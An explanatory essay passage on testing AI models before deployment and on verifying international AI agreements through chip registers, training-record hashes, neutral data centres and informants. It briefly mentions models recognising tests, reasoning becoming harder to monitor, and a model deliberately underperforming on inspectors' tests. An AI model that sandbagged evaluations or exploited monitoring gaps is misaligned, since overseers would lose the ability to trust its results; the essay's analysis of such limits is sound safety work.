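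The 20 models may also be less independent than they look. If they were all variations on four designs, and each design either has the fault or doesn't, the record contains only four cases and the chance rises to 1/6. A model also counts as free of the fault only if a search would have found the fault.

A developer can make the record more relevant by explaining why the new model resembles the old ones. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective training compute from the previous model to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation, so it's a reasonable guide to whether a model might have made a large jump in ability. It's a much weaker guide to whether people can still read the model's reasoning.

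### Why some testers ignore the architecture

A tester who sees only requests and replies can reasonably object to much of this. The rule of three doesn't depend on a model's architecture. If 30,000 independent requests represent real use and the new model leaks on none of them, the upper bound on its leak rate is one in 10,000, whether it is a transformer or Mamba. Tests of behaviour may also be more relevant than a theory about how the model works. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, even though its reasoning was harder to monitor.

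The Ariane 5 accident partly supports this view. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure if engineers had fed the unit simulated signals from the expected flight and tilted it on a turntable. They could have run this test without suspecting the number conversion. They had tested the unit for environmental conditions beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to require, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, and in the main flight simulations they replaced the real units with software imitations.

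The method doesn't depend on the architecture, but the choice of test inputs does. Engineers had to know that the new rocket flew differently before they could simulate its flight. Similarly, a tester has to know that a model has a long-term memory before she can fill it with realistic notes, and that the model fills in blanks before she can try a prompt with gaps. Old results also don't carry over, because they came from a different model.

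Even tests of behaviour may depend on a model's written reasoning. Graders in OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, rely on it when they look for deception. If a new architecture makes the reasoning less informative, the measured failure rate will fall even if the behaviour stays the same. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

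### When an assessment should expire

Bowman and colleagues described Anthropic's risks as of summer 2025 and discussed later models only briefly. They defined a scope of applicability for their pilot report so that its conclusion could cover future models that were similar enough. METR agreed that the risk was low for any model within this scope and that Opus 4.1 fell within it. However, the public version left out some of the information METR had used to compare the models, so readers had to trust METR's judgment that they were similar enough.

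According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model doesn't reach an alert level set below a capability threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the threshold. Suppose the alert level is a quarter of the threshold and the ability doubles every 3.6 months. A model just below the alert level would then be about seven months from the threshold, so testing every six months would be enough. But if unwritten reasoning went from about three minutes to between 15 and 40, as the estimates for Astra suggest, it doubled two to four times. An increase that large between two tests would take a model from just below the alert level past the threshold.

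The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also pointed out that developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that a model must lack for the case to hold, such as awareness of its own situation, because these abilities make products more useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

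Medical regulators have a more detailed system. Since 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to get advance approval for certain changes through a predetermined change control plan. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance for AI software, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans might have approval to retrain it on images from a new scanner, but would need a new review before adding treatment recommendations.

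This works best for changes the maker can describe in advance. A plan for an AI assistant could cover new wording in its instructions or an extra language, with a fixed set of tests for each. It couldn't sensibly cover an architecture that nobody has designed yet, because nobody would know which tests to specify.

The firm could combine all three kinds of rule. It might let the supplier change the assistant's instructions after 30,000 clean tests, and require a new assessment every six months regardless. A new architecture, continued learning or a new kind of memory would end the approval immediately. The approval would also end if the written reasoning began to reveal planted leaks less often, because that could happen without any change the supplier had thought to report. The merger folder would stay disconnected until someone had redone the parts of the safety case that the change had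 invalidated.

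## Verifying claims and agreements between rival states

A firm can keep an AI office assistant disconnected from its merger folder until the supplier has tested the assistant again. A government has no such control over a rival state, which can train whatever models it likes and let nobody else test them. If the two states agree on a limit, each must check whether the other is keeping to it. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

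Compliance verification means checking whether a state does what it has declared or agreed to do. A government may want to establish that its rival's declared systems follow the rules, that the rival has no undeclared systems, or that the rival's systems are safe. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

Suppose states A and B agree to declare every training job that uses more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and to test the resulting model for weapons-related abilities before anyone uses it. When A declares a job, B's inspectors know which data centre ran it and which records to ask for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into confirming that the model came from the training A described, and then confirming that it has the properties the rules require.

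To establish that A has no undeclared systems, the inspectors have to account for all the work done in A's known data centres and show that A has no hidden ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but would find it very hard to prove that no secret team is at work.

Even if the inspectors found every model in A, they wouldn't know whether the models were safe. They would face the same problems as the developers, including models that recognise tests, but with less time and access. Baker and colleagues leave this question to others. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below some limit on a test, but somebody would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on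 limits on computing power for a similar reason. Ideally, states might have to approve a safety case before dangerous development went ahead, but AI safety is still too poorly understood for that.

### What else inspectors would learn

To convince B, A has to reveal information that B may be able to use for other purposes. An inspector can copy A's methods from its training code, or take the model itself by copying the weights. Even the addresses of data centres are sensitive if A's armed forces depend on the chips inside. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would learn things about his security services that foreign powers could use against him. So a refusal to cooperate isn't proof of a violation, although Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation.

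In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

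Daley thinks AI could make such bargains harder to keep. Better AI analysis could help B's inspectors detect more violations from the same records, but also infer more of A's secrets. A would then want to hand over less. That would leave B with more doubt, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access.

### How nuclear inspectors came to certify absence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on this problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Originally, a state declared its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors counted the material, sealed it, filmed it and looked for shortfalls big enough that a state might make a bomb from what was missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly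 enriched uranium.

Iraq passed these audits through the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors given exceptional powers by the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had been checking declared material. The audits had missed the programme because they covered only what Iraq had declared.

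The IAEA then set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. States that accept it must report on their uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also take swabs, which may pick up microscopic particles of enriched uranium. The agency combines the results with satellite images, trade data and information from other governments.

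With the access granted by the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can report that it has found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in a state, and conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely inspectors were to detect such material or activities. States must also consent to the access, and Iran had not accepted the protocol when an opposition group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

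*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this system is often invoked as a model for AI, but warns that the comparison has important limits. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and can leave traces that last for years, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that ran a chatbot. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours, which is impossible with plutonium. The computation needed for a given AI ability also shrinks every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

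The IAEA mainly inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would have to bind the states leading in AI. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI researchers often confuse the IAEA's work inside a state with arms control between states. Arms control has no general template. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles required extremely intrusive inspections, while monitors of the treaty banning nuclear tests work entirely from a distance.

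### Counting chips and reading their records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might do something similar for AI. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so an international body could start by counting the chips as they left and keeping a register of who owned each one. Inspectors would then pick chips from the register at random and check that the owner still had them.

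The register limits how much computing a state can hide. Suppose A has bought a million chips like Nvidia's H100, and inspectors can account for 970,000. A can use at most the other 30,000 for undeclared work, unless it also has unregistered chips, such as untraceable ones sold before the register existed. But at Shavit's figure of about 10^15 operations a second per chip, 30,000 chips at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in 39 days, so accounting for 97 per cent of the chips would not be enough to enforce the agreement.

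Each registered chip would also keep a record of its work. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, built-in software would pause the chip and store a hash of the part of the model's weights in its memory. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it isn't feasible to find different data that gives the same string. The inspectors can't reconstruct the weights from the hash, but A can't later pretend that the chip held something else.

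Suppose A runs a forbidden job on 4,000 of its 100,000 chips for a year after passing the agreed limit. A chip picked at random has a 4 per cent chance of being one of the 4,000, and each of those has a 95 per cent chance of having stored at least one record in a given month. So each chip inspected has about a 3.8 per cent chance of yielding evidence. If the inspectors check five chips a month, or 60 in the year, their chance of catching the job is 1 − 0.962^60, or about 90 per cent.

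| Operations in the forbidden job | Chips to inspect a year, if the state owns 100,000 H100s | If it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (about the size of GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit calculated these numbers for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a job that reaches at least twice the limit, since records made before the job passes the limit prove nothing. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. With chips three times as fast as an H100, catching jobs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

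The hash only shows that the chip held certain numbers. State A must then hand over a record of the training that produced them: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved along the way. Re-running all the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the inspectors pick pairs of consecutive copies at random and re-run only the training between them. The result should match the later copy closely but not perfectly, because of small random differences in the hardware.

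Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and state A has faked 50 of them. An inspector who re-runs 45 segments at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding a fake, using 4.5 per cent of the original computation. If A needs to fake only one segment, the chance falls to 4.5 per cent. Researchers have forged records that passed an early version of this test, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. A partial remedy is to make A store a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when A can't yet know which weights the chips will record.

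The chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds one, the owner must be allowed to exempt some chips, and the guarantee won't cover them.

### Inspecting code and weights in a neutral data centre

A wouldn't let foreign inspectors take its training records home. Shavit proposed re-running the segments on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Harack and colleagues developed this into a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. A would load its code and weights, and the computers would confirm that their hashes matched those recorded earlier. B would load its tests, which A couldn't see and so couldn't train its model to pass. Only the results would leave the building.

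The hashes could come from security features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices on the cables between machines. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install the cable devices after a few months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years to spread, and neither side could check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Even if the neutral data centre worked perfectly, A's model could still deliberately underperform on B's tests.

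Several groups built or tested parts of such a system in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world as it enters or leaves. The method is not designed to find undeclared computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove mathematically that this model produced each answer. A state could use such proofs to show which model it was running, but not that the model was safe or that no other model was running elsewhere.

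Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside a chip to measure the electric current it drew. A monitor learned to recognise permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model), and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. By the rule of three, its true miss rate for episodes like these is probably below 1.6 per cent. But Kimpson devised the five methods used to hide the training, and a state might devise others. When the chip's owner secretly ran training while the monitor was learning, the monitor could also miss later training without any sign of a fault.

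False alarms would also be a problem. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm isn't enough to estimate the rate accurately, but at that rate each chip would produce about 1,000 a year, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 100 million. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before accusing anyone.

Kimpson's monitor suits an agreement that stops all training and permits only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in verifying this simpler rule first but warns against relying on it alone. A limit on training is harder to verify than a ban, but states might accept it more readily because some training could continue.

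### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These are the closest to ready, because governments already use them in other fields. They may also be the best way to find a hidden data centre, where inspectors have installed no devices.

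Nobody knows how reliably whistleblowers would expose a secret project. If 200 people know about one and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Both figures would be lower if the team were loyal or if the government threatened the families of anyone who talked. As AI does more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people.

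### What a 5 per cent sample would catch

Suppose state A declares 1,000 training jobs a year, 20 of which break the rules, and each declared job has a 5 per cent chance of being examined by inspectors. If the inspectors recognise every violation they examine, they have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of catching at least one of the 20. If they recognise only 80 per cent of the violations they examine, the chance falls to 56 per cent.

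A could improve its odds by combining the 20 jobs into one large job, which the inspectors would have only a 5 per cent chance of examining. Shavit's scheme avoids this by sampling chips instead of jobs, because a large job leaves records on many chips. The inspectors could also examine every job above a certain size and sample only the smaller ones.

If the 20 jobs are at an undeclared site, the inspectors will catch none of them, whether they examine 5 per cent or all of the declared jobs. If B thinks A is equally likely to cheat at a declared site or a hidden one, its 64 per cent chance of catching A falls to 32 per cent, and even a perfect examination of every declared job would raise it only to 50 per cent. Beyond some point, B should therefore spend its money on tracing chips and recruiting informants instead of examining more declared jobs, a change of approach that inspectors in Iraq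 also needed.

### How far limits on computing power still work

All the chip-based schemes assume that dangerous models need a lot of computation. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI by tracking chips and limiting the computation used in training.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders had usually overestimated this number. An agreement that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models, even with perfect inspection. A limit of 10^25 might cover more of them, but inspectors would need to check roughly ten times as many chips, and the rules would apply to many more harmless projects.

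The limit would also have to keep falling. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and inspectors would have to check 27 times as many chips to catch it. Harack and colleagues assumed rapid progress in algorithms when they judged which agreements states could verify. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so controlling a state's total supply of chips could slow that research even when no single job exceeds a limit.

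Developers can get around such limits through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Their model gains some of the stronger model's ability for much less computation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An inspector who had the training data might recognise another model's answers in it, but would never see the data if the training run was too small to declare.

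A state's companies can also rent chips in another country. A register shows who owns a chip but not who is using it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce such a rule, a government needs the data centres to identify their customers, much as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this approach misses companies that use their own chips, because they deal with no such intermediary. Daley adds that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on the cooperation of every other country that hosts the chips.

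### Secret tests and missing signatures

Rivalry also affects what governments reveal about their own testing. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the government was in effect licensing models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

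States have good reason to keep parts of their test suites private, as Harack and colleagues advise, so that developers and rivals can't prepare for them. But if a government also withholds the number of tests, the standard for passing and the list of dangers covered, foreign governments can't tell how much evidence of safety a clean result provides. Few of those governments can repeat the tests themselves. According to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.

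International commitments have been weak where rivalry is strongest. On 9 November 2026, six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Such wording would make it hard to show that a signer had broken its promise.

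Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes an earlier brief in which the UN's Scientific Advisory Board set out what such oversight might check: how developers trained a system, what it can do, and whether they tested it properly. An overseer would need access to models and records that the leading states have so far kept to themselves.

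Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a planned US-China dialogue on AI safety that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society wrote. Researchers are preparing options for such talks. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discussed how to turn general aims into specific claims that each side could check in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, but cautioned that the available methods vary in maturity.

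### Whether states could catch enough cheating to deter it

Verification can sustain an agreement without catching every violation, as long as it makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, he told senators that "absolute, 100 percent verification" didn't exist. Suppose a state gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if caught. It does better to comply when the chance of detection is above G/(G + L). That threshold is 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, and about 91 per cent if the gain is ten times the loss.

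Those who think verification is feasible expect several imperfect methods to work well enough in combination. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 88 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every practical problem they identified, but they think a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers have done much more work. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on weapons that contain AI.

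But the layers may not be independent. If A hides a data centre full of unregistered chips, the three technical layers would miss it, and the other three together would catch it only 66 per cent of the time. Intelligence services and whistle-blowers may also fail together if A keeps the project small. Even successful detection may come too late. Inspectors can watch a state destroy forbidden missiles, but by the time they find a forbidden model, A may have copied its weights to places they will never find.

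The two sides disagree mainly about the size of G. Daley argues that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would gain so much by staying ahead that it would have little reason to accept monitoring. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Daley thinks that if neither side expects a small lead to last, both might accept a more modest agreement to warn each other of large training jobs without limiting them. A state that cheats on such an agreement gains only surprise, so a lower chance of detection may be enough to deter it.

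On present evidence, states could probably deter large violations in known data centres within a few years if they start building the equipment now. They would be much less able to deter small or hidden projects, and they would have no agreed way to verify that a rival's model is safe. Panda expects the main obstacles to be political, as they were with nuclear weapons.

A total halt to training would be easier to check than a limit, because an inspector can tell that a building is drawing no power much more easily than what 100,000 running chips are computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by the LessWrong user David (in Somerville), suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. States would then need those tools to switch the data centres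 back on.
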